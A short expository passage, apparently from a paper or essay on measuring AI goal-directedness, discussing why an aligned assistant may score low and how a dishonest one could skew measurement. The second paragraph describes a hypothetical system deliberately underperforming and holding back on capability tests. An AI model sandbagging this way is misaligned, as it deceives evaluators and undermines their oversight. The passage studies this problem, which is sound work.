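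An aligned policy may also get a low score. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud. Similarly, an assistant that could finish a filing only by forging a signature ought to leave it unfinished. It would then score lower on its assigned task, although it might be doing exactly what the user would want.

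A dishonest system could also distort the measurement of its capabilities. Suppose an assistant can file 97 percent of documents correctly but deliberately gets only 60 percent right. If we know its real ability, its score is about 0.57. If it also holds back when we test its ability, we will conclude that 60 percent is its best and give it a perfect score of 1. A simple amortized policy like the filing network presumably can't do this on purpose, so the main difficulty there is finding out what it can do. For a system that can recognize a test, we would need evidence about its motives before trusting a measure of its effort.
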